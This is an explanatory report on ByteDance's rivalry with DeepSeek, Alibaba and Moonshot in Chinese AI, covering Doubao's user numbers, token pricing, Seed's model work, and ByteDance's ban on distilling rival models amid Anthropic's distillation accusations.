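# ByteDance's competition with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in Chinese AI

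## Who are the four companies, and what did DeepSeek's R1 change for ByteDance?

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company founded by Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo in 2012. It owns the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok, and has run the chatbot Doubao since August 2023. In the last quarter of 2024, Doubao had more daily users than any other chatbot in China. DeepSeek, a far smaller company from Hangzhou, overtook it on 28 January 2025 with an app launched 17 days earlier. Doubao has since regained the lead, but the episode led ByteDance to compete on the quality of its models as well as on its number of users. Its rivals include DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, the e-commerce group Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot AI.

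All four companies build large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer what users type. Sellers charge by the token, which is about a word or part of one, for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. Gordon (2025) reports in *China's ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S* that in late 2025 business customers paid ByteDance 2.6 yuan (37 cents) per million tokens for its basic model, and DeepSeek about 42 cents. A million tokens is several novels' worth of text, so a single question costs next to nothing and a seller needs enormous volume to earn anything.

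A model's weights are the billions of learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, usually through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back, or it can publish them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open-weight when its weights are free to download, use and modify. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's involvement, including people with bad intentions. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives cyberattacks as an example of such misuse.

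### The four companies

ByteDance funds its AI work from its very large business outside AI. It is private and publishes no accounts, but media estimates collected by Gordon put its revenue at $155 billion and its 2024 profit at $33 billion. AI Proem's *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy*, a newsletter profile from mid-2025, describes how ByteDance sells companies access to the models behind Doubao but keeps those models closed. ByteDance does publish the weights of some other models, such as its Seed-OSS line.

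DeepSeek grew out of finance. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng (not to be confused with Liang Rubo, now ByteDance's chief executive), co-founded a hedge fund in 2015 that trades using mathematical algorithms, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025). DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Liang Wenfeng contributed about 20 billion yuan of that, which Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, interprets as a way to keep control. By October, DeepSeek was close to completing another round of about 100 billion yuan, with the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest investors, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL*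 (2026). DeepSeek's revenue comes mostly from API access, at an annual rate that reached $1 billion in September 2026.

DeepSeek is known for releasing its models' weights openly, and it says it will continue to do so, but now with conditions. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises a December 2026 policy under which DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a model that reaches the global frontier in a risk area such as cyberattacks unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety.

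Alibaba sells goods online and computing power through its cloud, and its Qwen models bring customers to the cloud. As a listed company, it can raise money from the public, and in 2026 it announced a share placement of HK$80 billion for AI, its first since listing in Hong Kong, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). For years Alibaba gave its models away, and by September 2025 Qwen was the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. But customers can only use Qwen4-Max, its flagship of November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters (another word for weights), through an API or Alibaba's own apps. Earlier Qwen flagships were open, as Stan (2026) notes in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba still gives away smaller models of the same generation. It promised to open them one after another, according to TMTPost's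 *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, and released the first weights within three weeks, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up in which Alibaba has invested, makes the Kimi chatbot and models, whose strengths are coding and using software tools. It relies on investors' money. Huxiu estimates that Moonshot's fundraising in 2026 came to about $7.5 billion, while the combined yearly revenue of Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third developer, Zhipu, was roughly $2 billion. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, with open weights but under its own licence, which Huxiu interprets as an attempt to earn money from businesses that build on the model. Alibaba competes with Moonshot despite its investment. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) notes that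 when Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it advertised higher coding scores than those of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Who does what inside ByteDance

ByteDance splits its AI work between research, consumer products and cloud sales. Seed, a team the company set up in 2023, does the research and builds the models from offices in Beijing, Singapore and Palo Alto. Its largest part handles language models and has separate groups for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data), post-training (the later stage, which shapes how it behaves) and evaluation. Other parts work on video, images and science.

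In the second half of 2023, ByteDance created a division named Flow for consumer AI applications such as the Doubao app. Volcano Engine, a cloud business that dates from 2021, sells Seed's models to other companies and later sold DeepSeek's as well. "Doubao" is both the name of the app and the brand under which Volcano Engine sells Seed's models.

Research and product work overlap at Seed. Zhang Chi, who worked there from 2025 to 2026, said in the Into Asia podcast episode *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that the pre-training and post-training groups are responsible for how the models perform in live products and have to fix the failures. At first, his own group's only goal was a good result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he suspected management wanted mostly for publicity. After a silver-medal performance in the summer of 2025, the group also had to help with the main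 models, which he found duller.

### A market leader that thought itself late

Doubao led at the end of 2024 despite a late start, having launched nine months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In late January 2024 ByteDance's CEO, Liang Rubo, told staff that they were "not sensitive enough to external changes" and had begun to talk about ChatGPT only in 2023. He feared that slowness would turn ByteDance into a "mediocre organization", and cited a task that planners had estimated at 1,000 person-days before a closer look cut it to 15. *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave* (Lim, 2024) took these remarks from excerpts that ByteDance itself posted, so the company evidently wanted people to read them. ByteDance made "sense of crisis" its slogan for the year.

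The year then went well for ByteDance. Doubao led in users, and one of its models ranked second to OpenAI's GPT-4 among closed models on the objective questions in an evaluation called FlagEval. Seed was chasing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and Zhang, a former employee, says the team believed it had caught up by December 2024, "by their own standard". He joined later and heard this from colleagues. Still, the story is unflattering to the team, which lends it some credibility, and it fits the dates. OpenAI had released a different type of model in September 2024, so Seed's target was out of date before the team reached it.

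### January and February 2025

That type is the reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. An ordinary model asked how many days lie between 11 January and 3 March may just produce a number. A reasoning model first writes that January has 20 days left, adds 28 for February and 3 for March, perhaps checks whether it is a leap year, and then gives 51. The extra steps take more tokens and time, but they greatly improve results in mathematics and programming.

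R1 was DeepSeek's reasoning model. It compared well with leading American models and cost much less, and DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. (DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had come out a month earlier with limits on large-scale commercial use.)

Written-out reasoning is also useful to other developers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at algebra. It can send 10,000 algebra problems to another developer's stronger model, collect the worked solutions, and train its own model to reproduce them. The student model learns much of the method without the company having to work out how to teach it from scratch. The stronger model's developer may forbid this. ByteDance had already been in trouble over something similar. Lim recalls a December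 2023 report that the company was using OpenAI's technology to train its own chatbot, against OpenAI's terms, after which OpenAI suspended its account. Seed's management now rejects distillation. Yicai's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) quotes a senior Seed executive as saying that the borrowed data would raise a model's scores quickly but make it hard to tell how good the underlying pre-training had been.

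The DeepSeek app came out on 11 January 2025, and R1 followed later in the month. On 27 January the app topped Apple's free download charts in China and in the United States, where it pushed ChatGPT into second place. The same day Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, had the largest one-day loss of value in US stock market history. On 28 January DeepSeek passed Doubao to become the most used Chinese chatbot. Within 21 days of its launch it had more than 20 million daily users, second in the world to ChatGPT. *ByteDance's Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage* (Lv, 2025) gives these dates and counts. Some people used DeepSeek out of curiosity during a fortnight of worldwide headlines, and its audience was worldwide while Doubao's was Chinese. Even allowing for both, DeepSeek took less than three weeks to overtake an audience that ByteDance had spent a year and a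 half building.

Liang Rubo addressed the whole company on 13 February. According to Lv, he said that OpenAI had released a model with long chains of reasoning the previous September, so DeepSeek had not invented them. ByteDance had recognised the importance of the change but moved too slowly, he said, and could have had similar results sooner with more attention. He also repeated, more sharply, the previous year's complaint that the leading AI start-ups had begun work between 2018 and 2021, while ByteDance's twice-yearly technical review first discussed models like GPT in 2023. For 2025, he said, ByteDance would pursue the upper limits of "intelligence" rather than daily users for any one product, including Doubao. He expected this to encourage experiments and make the company less likely to miss the next technical milestone.

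His diagnosis is a little kind to ByteDance. If the company saw the shift and was merely slow to respond, it only needs to move faster. Zhang's account suggests a less comfortable explanation, that the research team measured itself against the wrong model and met the standard it had set. Both can be true in an organisation of thousands, where some people will have understood OpenAI's September release while the plan stayed the same.

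### Why the size of the winner mattered

ByteDance knows how to win users from competitors. It has a decade of experience with recommendation algorithms, can steer users from Douyin to a new app, and can outspend almost anyone on marketing. If another large company had beaten Doubao with a better design or a bigger campaign, ByteDance could have improved its own design or spent more on marketing.

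DeepSeek had a few hundred people and hardly tried to compete on product. Liang Wenfeng told 暗涌Waves in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the company did not do applications, "just research and exploration". Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, notes from a January 2025 discussion among people in the Chinese AI field, describes a laboratory that had dropped whole lines of work, such as models that handle images as well as text, and that ranked commercial returns below progress in its models. People downloaded its fairly bare app because of the model inside it. This meant that ByteDance's advantage in distribution, its greatest strength, could disappear within weeks if somebody else had a better model.

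It also meant that ByteDance's greater spending had not produced the better model. ByteDance was reportedly the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips in China, and DeepSeek had trained R1 with far fewer resources. Losing to a poorer rival suggested that ByteDance had been investing in the wrong things, rather than that its investment needed more time to pay off. Grace Shao, an analyst whom Gordon quotes, thought that China's large technology companies had grown complacent because of the success of their older businesses and were "just kind of cruising".

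The damage extended beyond one app because Seed supplies models to products across ByteDance, so a weakness in its research weakens all of them. R1's open weights also made the model available to every competitor. Tencent built DeepSeek into WeChat, which has more than a billion users, and the search company Baidu and the delivery company Meituan added it to their apps. Doubao kept using its own models, which now had to be better than a model its rivals could get for free.

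R1's success may have been partly a matter of price. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that users took to DeepSeek's models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, not because they were the best at everything. If so, ByteDance lost less ground in science than the speech of 13 February implied, but such models are still a problem for a company that sells closed models by the token.

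## Why did ByteDance sell DeepSeek's models while building its own?

On 4 February 2025, a week after DeepSeek overtook ByteDance's Doubao, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, began selling access to DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Tencent's cloud did the same that day, and Baidu and Alibaba had started a day earlier (Chen and Zheng, *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Embrace DeepSeek*, 2025). This made commercial sense because a cloud business earns money from whichever model its customers want. It did not help Seed, ByteDance's model team, build a model that customers would want more.

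### Selling a rival's model

When a customer uses R1 on Volcano Engine, the model runs on ByteDance's computers and the customer pays ByteDance for the tokens. R1's licence lets companies host the model without paying DeepSeek. In February 2025, DeepSeek charged 16 yuan per million tokens of output, and Baidu charged 8 yuan. A firm whose customer-service software generated a billion tokens a month would have paid 16,000 yuan to DeepSeek or 8,000 to Baidu.

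A customer is worth more than these sums, because a firm that runs its AI on a cloud tends to keep its data there and buy other services too. If Volcano Engine had refused to offer R1, firms that wanted it could have gone to Alibaba or Tencent right away.

Hosting a competitor's models has drawbacks. Every host sells the same weights, so customers compare prices, and Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba all began with free trials. Customers who build their software around DeepSeek's model have less reason to try Seed's. The host also depends on the competitor continuing to publish its weights, and DeepSeek has now attached conditions to doing so.

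The arrangement works well for ByteDance in Tesla's Model Y L, a car for the Chinese market. Doubao handles voice commands, such as navigation, music, air conditioning and questions about the manual, while a DeepSeek model handles open-ended conversation. Lv (2025), in *Tesla Taps TikTok's Volcano Engine to Power Model Y L*, found this division in Tesla's terms of use. ByteDance supplies both models through Volcano Engine, so it kept all of this business, and its own model is the one that operates the car.

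ByteDance did not put DeepSeek's models in its Doubao app, although Tencent added them to its own chatbot, Yuanbao. Developers learn where a model fails from its conversations with users, so ByteDance would have learned much less about Seed's models if Doubao's users had been talking to R1. ByteDance's coding tool, Trae, did use outside models, so Seed missed much of the usage data it needed to improve at code.

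### Speeding up Seed

In early 2025 ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, who now runs Seed, from Google DeepMind. Around the same time it set up Seed Edge, a group for long-term research, and exempted it from the company's usual targets and performance reviews. Researchers reviewed every few months have good reason to choose projects they can finish in time. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that Zhu Wenjia, a Seed manager responsible for post-training, said the exemption was meant to protect long exploration. In October 2025 Seed Edge researchers published Ouro, a set of small models that pass text through the same layers several times to get more computation from the same number of weights.

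Seed answered R1 on 10 April 2025, less than three months after R1's release. The technical report *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of which are active for each token. The model beat R1 in mathematics and competitive programming but trailed OpenAI's o3. On everyday requests that don't need long reasoning, human evaluators gave it 8% more positive feedback than R1.

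Seed's training method matters for the later argument about distillation. Human experts first worked with an internal model to write a few dozen good examples of long reasoning. Seed trained a model on these, had it attempt many more problems, and kept the solutions that led to correct answers. These solutions made up most of the 400,000 examples used in a first round of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tried problems with known answers, and training strengthened whatever had led to a right one. To judge the answers, Seed built a second model that could recognise, for instance, that 2<sup>19</sup> and 524288 are the same number.

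So the reasoning examples came from inside ByteDance. However, Seed used unnamed "SOTA reasoning models" (state of the art), possibly from other companies, to find mistakes in its answer key, and people checked the disputed cases. Checking an answer key is very different from copying another model's reasoning, but even a team that avoids distillation may therefore have a use for its rivals' models.

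ByteDance also hired from its rivals. Zhou Chang came from Alibaba on annual pay of at least ten million yuan and brought more than a dozen former colleagues. Alibaba began arbitration over his non-compete agreement. He had reportedly left by November 2026. According to 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, much of his work passed to Zeng Yan, who had joined ByteDance straight from university in 2021.

ByteDance appears to have raised its 2026 capital budget substantially and discussed raising it much further, though reports differ on the amount. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a budget of 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026, slightly more than the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). By May 2026 Bloomberg had reported that management was considering $70 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027.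 In August 雷峰网's *赌注十万亿* put the 2026 figure at a little over 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion). This report and Bloomberg's may both be accurate, because Bloomberg's figure was a proposal.

Some of the money is for a much larger model. On 7 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was training one with up to 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. Reuters could not verify this. The evening before, the Chinese outlet LatePost had reported a size of more than 5 trillion. 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) compares the two accounts and adds that pre-training would take three to six months and that the final size would be settled later. The project's stage is also uncertain, since TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes a model still under discussion.

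A model of that size needs chips that other projects would otherwise use. Seed had grown into separate teams for text, code, images and reasoning, many with their own data and post-training staff. In August 2026 it created four departments that span these subjects: one for pre-training data, one for reinforcement learning, and two for post-training, one serving work products and the other chat. 钛媒体 attributes the change to a shortage of computing power, which meant ByteDance could no longer pursue many lines of research at once. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, reportedly told AI staff that the company would catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in "2029 or 2030" at the earliest.

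### The ban on distillation

Distillation would have been a quicker way for Seed to catch up. In late July 2026 Zhang Yiming told the whole team at a meeting that Seed would not rely on distillation, even if it fell behind its rivals for a time. An insider cited in 罗's *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (2026) said that the ban extends to open-weight models and that ByteDance monitors API use to enforce it. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) notes that the first reports described a statement to Seed, not a companywide rule. The ban may also not cover every kind of distillation, since developers routinely train small models on their own larger ones and nobody in this dispute objects to that.

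The policy dates from 2023, according to reporting by The Information summarised in Stan's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (2026). The fullest history is *反蒸馏* (2026), by the WeChat commentator 胡说成理, which dates the first rule to April 2023, when ByteDance forbade staff to add text generated by OpenAI's GPT models to training data. After press reports in December 2023 led OpenAI to suspend its account, ByteDance said it had used GPT-generated data to annotate training material early in the project and had removed it around the middle of the year.

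Researchers then reportedly tried three times to get the policy relaxed:

- In January 2025, after R1, some proposed using the outputs of closed American models to repair specific weaknesses in reasoning.
- In late 2025 the argument was about chips. American laboratories had Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which export controls kept from Chinese companies, and distilled data would have been a substitute for computing power that ByteDance could not buy.
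- In July 2026, after Kimi K3, the proposal was to distil only open-weight models, which involves no false accounts and less legal risk.

Management turned down all three. This sequence of events comes from a single outlet's reporting, as 胡说成理 warns, but several have confirmed Zhang Yiming's July statement through their own sources.

### What Anthropic accuses the others of

By then distillation had become a political issue. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese developer MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly gained access through resellers. In June Anthropic similarly accused Alibaba in a letter to a US Senate committee.

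| Company | Exchanges alleged | What they allegedly sought | Public reply by mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewordings | none to Anthropic; denied copying OpenAI's reasoning for R1 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, computer use, vision | none |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | none |
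| Alibaba | 28.8 million in 44 days | not stated in the press accounts | says it does not train on proprietary models' outputs |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, and traced DeepSeek's to particular researchers. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these companies and supports export controls, and it has not published the underlying records. It could see only the questions and answers, not what the companies did with them. DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges is small beside the others, but it could matter if the exchanges were well chosen, since Seed's first reasoning model used 400,000 examples in its opening round of training.

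DeepSeek's denial concerns a different company and an earlier model. DeepSeek told reviewers at the journal Nature that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that text it had gathered from the web might contain GPT-4's output. The same is probably true by now of every developer that trains on the web.

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 into Kimi K3. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then raised the possibility of sanctions. Researchers at two American institutes, AI2 and Laude, doubted the charge because Fable 5 had been available for only a few weeks when K3 came out. Their objection does not apply to Anthropic's February accusation, which concerned earlier versions of Claude.

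### Why ByteDance abstains

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is on none of these lists. The Information suggested that ByteDance avoids distillation because an accusation could bring American retaliation against its overseas business. On 6 August 2026, Liang Rubo dismissed this as pure speculation. He told staff that the real reason was to have the team delay gratification and build a sound technical base.

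Almost any chief executive would say this, so the policy itself is better evidence. It began three years before anyone threatened sanctions over distillation, which weakens The Information's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because TikTok was already in political trouble in Washington in 2023. 胡说成理 puts more weight on the policy's inclusion of open-weight models, arguing that a company can run Kimi K3 on its own servers without breaking any terms of service, so a rule meant to avoid American anger wouldn't need to forbid it. This is a good argument, but it has been weaker since 22 July. If American officials believe that K3 contains abilities taken from Fable 5, they could accuse a company that trained on K3 of acquiring those abilities indirectly.

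Zhu Wenjia gave the technical case at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony on 3 December 2026, in a talk that 王 reproduces in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026). His main point, which a Seed executive had also made to Yicai, was that distilled data hides whether pre-training has improved. Suppose a team tries two pre-training recipes, and the first is clearly better. If the team then trains both models on many of a stronger model's answers, both may score similarly, and the team can no longer tell which recipe to use for the next, more expensive run. Zhu added that distillation is becoming less valuable. He expects models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would leave less for a rival to copy.

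He spoke of adding "several T" of distilled data, meaning trillions of tokens. Anthropic's figures are far smaller. Even if each of the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba ran to 10,000 tokens, they would total only 288 billion. Anyone who wants trillions would do better to run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no other company can close their account. If Zhu's concern is genuine, open-weight models are the larger temptation, and a ban that left them out would achieve little.

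Seed had acted on a similar concern before the dispute became public. When it released Seed-OSS in August 2025, it published one base model trained with synthetic instruction data (examples written by a model) and another trained without it, because such data might interfere with later research. This makes the technical explanation more credible than Liang's statement alone would. The political explanation could also be true, since ByteDance could believe that distillation is bad research practice and also be glad that avoiding it keeps the company off Anthropic's list.

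### What abstaining costs

Employees told The Information that people at ByteDance see the ban as one reason its language models have fallen behind those of other Chinese labs. Liang Rubo acknowledged in August that the gap with the leading foreign models had widened and that Doubao was not outstanding at coding.

The ban probably hurts most in coding and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. To teach a model to fix a fault in a large program, a developer needs records of the whole job, including which files to open, what to test, and what to do when the first repair fails. A strong model can produce such a record in minutes, while a skilled programmer takes hours. Anthropic says all three campaigns it described in February targeted these abilities.

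The ban probably isn't the whole explanation. Zhu listed other disadvantages relative to the leading American labs, including less useful data from users and much less pre-training data. Industry estimates suggest that those labs train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, perhaps half of them synthetic. That is several times what Chinese companies use. These disadvantages explain ByteDance's gap with the American labs better than its gap with Moonshot, which has fewer people and chips than ByteDance. Moonshot may have benefited from distillation or focused on coding earlier, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

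### Ideas that pass in the open

Seed refuses to train on rivals' outputs, but it and its rivals can still learn from each other because Chinese laboratories publish much of their research. One of DeepSeek's recent advances, for example, began at ByteDance.

A language model processes text in layers. In the standard design, each layer adds its result to a running signal, so the original information can travel through the whole network unchanged. In late 2024, researchers on ByteDance's Seed team proposed Hyper-Connections, which replace the single signal with several parallel signals and let the model learn how to mix them between layers. They reported that one type of model learned 1.8 times as fast with this change.

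Training was hard to keep stable at large scale. If the mixing enlarges the signal by 10% at every layer, the signal is about 300 times too large after 60 layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper co-written by Liang Wenfeng, reports amplification of up to 3,000 times and erratic training in a model with 27 billion parameters. To prevent this, the researchers required the mixing weights to be non-negative and every row and column of them to add up to 1. With two signals of 10 and 2, for example, the first might become 70% of itself plus 30% of the other, and the second the reverse. The results are 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12. The total stays the same however many layers repeat this, so the signal cannot explode. With four parallel signals, the method added 6.7% to training time.

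DeepSeek then built the method into its next main model and credited Seed's paper, as described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Seed can benefit in turn because DeepSeek published its correction, which Seed can apply without using any output from DeepSeek's models.

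## Where does ByteDance lead its rivals in 2026, and where does it trail?

ByteDance has by far the most used chatbot in China, the largest share of the Chinese market for AI models in the cloud, and one of the best video generators in the world. It trails Alibaba and Tencent in office assistants and the much smaller Moonshot in coding. Its chatbot earned almost nothing in the first half of 2026, despite its huge audience.

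Most counts of Chinese app users come from QuestMobile, a research firm that estimates how many people open each app and how long they stay. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) gives the firm's September count of monthly users, the number of different people who open an app in a month. QuestMobile's autumn report adds how often people use each app, and *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (界面新闻, 2026) covers office assistants, which help with documents and meetings. Kimi's total comes from another firm, Xsignal, as reported in *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026). Xsignal tends to count more users than QuestMobile, so the comparison probably favors Kimi. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

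| Measure | ByteDance | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users per month | 419 million | 158 million | 123 million | 42 million | September 2026, 杨; Moonshot: July 2026, 杜 and 罗 |
| Uses per person per month | 72.0 | under 20 | 65.9 | 26.2 | September 2026, QuestMobile's autumn report |
| Office assistant users per month | 19.3 million | 46.7 million | – | – | October 2026, 界面新闻 |
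| Place in web coding | 16th | – | – | 2nd | Late July 2026, public leaderboard |

### How Doubao pulled ahead

By QuestMobile's count, Doubao was ahead of DeepSeek again by August 2025. In March 2026 it had 345 million monthly users, against 166 million for Qwen and 127 million for DeepSeek. In June it had 382 million, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). It gained another 37 million by September, while Qwen and DeepSeek together lost 16 million. Even if all 16 million had moved to Doubao, they would account for less than half of its growth, so many of its new users had probably not used a chatbot much before.

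ByteDance can reach potential users of its Doubao chatbot through Douyin, which had 1.03 billion monthly users in June. Competitors have to pay for advertising to reach the same audience. Doubao also suits people who dislike typing, because they can talk to it or photograph a medicine leaflet and ask what the small print means.

DeepSeek's users, however, spent slightly more time in their app in September than Doubao's did, averaging 136.7 minutes against 132.5. DeepSeek's average had risen by 9.5% since June, while Doubao's had fallen by 7.8%. Part of Doubao's fall may be due to the withdrawal of customised chatbots. Yicai reported that Doubao and Qwen would remove theirs on 15 July, and 杨 links a general dip in chatbot use that quarter to the decline of this feature. Doubao's users still spend more than three times as many minutes in the app in total as DeepSeek's, because there are far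 more of them.

Alibaba budgeted 3 billion yuan for a campaign to attract users to its Qwen chatbot over the Lunar New Year in February 2026. The campaign included coupons for bubble tea and other goods, which people ordered through the chatbot. Qwen had 72 million monthly users in January, 322 million in February, and between 170 and 190 million once the promotions ended, according to Xsignal figures cited in *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026). If the campaign explains the roughly 100 million users that Qwen gained and kept, the budget works out to about 30 yuan for each.

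Most of Qwen's monthly users don't open it every day. On 30 September it had 29 million daily users, or 18% of its monthly total, while Doubao had 181 million, or 43%. Infrequent use may matter less to Alibaba than it would to ByteDance, because someone who opens Qwen twice a month to order dinner brings business to Alibaba's shops and adds little to its computing costs.

### Selling tokens

ByteDance's Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, up from 120 billion a day in May 2024, according to *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro* (李, 2026). China used more than 500 trillion tokens a day that June, according to *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (TechNode, 2026). If the two counts are comparable, Doubao models handled about a third of the country's use.

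ByteDance's own products probably account for much of the 180 trillion tokens it processes each day. Customers used 1,944 trillion tokens on China's public clouds in 2025, and ByteDance's Volcano Engine had a 49.5% share, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). That is about 2.6 trillion a day. ByteDance also says that its daily total grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, which implies less than 18 trillion a day in mid-2025. Unless the two counts define use very differently, outside customers accounted for perhaps a seventh of the tokens that year, and ByteDance's own products, such as the Doubao app, for most of the rest. Volcano Engine does lead other clouds, but the 180 trillion figure greatly overstates its sales.

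Low prices helped ByteDance grow. DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024, and ByteDance joined within days, offering its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens of input. Alibaba cut its prices the following week. Prices for top models have since risen. Doubao 2.1 Pro, ByteDance's flagship of June 2026, costs 6 yuan per million tokens of input and 30 yuan per million of output. Input that the model has recently processed and stored costs 1.2 yuan per million tokens.

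The discount on stored input matters for agents because they resend the same files to the model at every step. Suppose an agent repairing a program sends 2 million tokens, including 1.5 million repeats, and the model writes 50,000 tokens in reply. The repeats cost 1.8 yuan, the new input 3 yuan and the output 1.5 yuan, or 6.3 yuan in total (about 90 cents). ByteDance says that 2.1 Pro costs nearly 80% less to use than Anthropic's frontier models. At these prices, the company can earn a substantial amount from a customer with many agents, which it could hardly do when a million tokens cost less than one yuan.

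### What a free chatbot costs

The Doubao app took in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from commissions on online shopping, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). More than 200 million people used the app each day, so the average user brought in less than 0.005 yuan a day.

LatePost put the app's computing costs at tens of millions of yuan a day. At 30 million, for example, each user would cost 0.15 yuan a day, thirty times what they brought in, and the app would lose about 10.6 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) a year. ByteDance could easily afford that on its 2024 profit. It would be harder to afford if profit fell by more than 70% in 2025, as people familiar with the matter told National Business Daily.

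In June 2026 ByteDance introduced paid plans for heavy users of Doubao and kept a free version. At a hypothetical price of 60 yuan a month, it would need 15 million subscribers to cover costs of 30 million yuan a day. That is under 4% of Doubao's monthly users, but subscribers would also use more computing than other users, so the number needed would be higher. 杨 reports that the number of users held steady after Doubao and Qwen began charging for extra features, so the charges don't seem to have driven people away, though user numbers don't show how many people pay.

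Businesses are more used to paying for software. In the summer of 2026 ByteDance brought together Doubao, Volcano Engine and Feishu, its workplace app for messages and documents, and merged the Feishu and Doubao product teams. According to Yicai, chief executive Liang Rubo explained in August that AI had become useful for work faster than expected. More than 90% of Feishu's new customers were also buying its AI products.

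ByteDance trails in office assistants. In October, Alibaba's had 46.7 million users and Tencent's WorkBuddy had 36.7 million, almost twice as many as ByteDance's Doubao Work. Alibaba's lead may not be very solid, however, because QuestMobile counted only 7.9 million users for its assistant in September. People rarely change how they work that quickly, so most of the jump more likely came from a promotion, a closer link to Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk, or a change in how users were counted.

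### Language models

Seed released Doubao 2.0 in February 2026 and Doubao 2.1 Pro, listed in rankings as Seed-2.1 Pro, on 23 June. According to 证券时报, the new model equalled or beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on several important tests of coding and agent work. These comparisons appear to be ByteDance's own, and Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5, earlier that month. At the launch, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, also gave a good demonstration, though one the company chose itself, in which more than 500 agents built a virtual city together.

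Outside rankings were less favorable to ByteDance. On Arena, a well-known ranking site, people give the same request to two unnamed models and vote for the better result. Arena turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, it topped Arena's board for building web pages with 1,679 points, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Late that month, K3 ranked second on a web-coding leaderboard, and ByteDance's Seed-2.1 Pro ranked 16th.

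Fourteen places is a large gap in a skill that customers pay for, even though web coding is a narrow test. A page that looks good and works at once can win a vote even if its code is hard to maintain, and a model's rank in web coding is weak evidence of how well it does other tasks, such as explaining a tax form.

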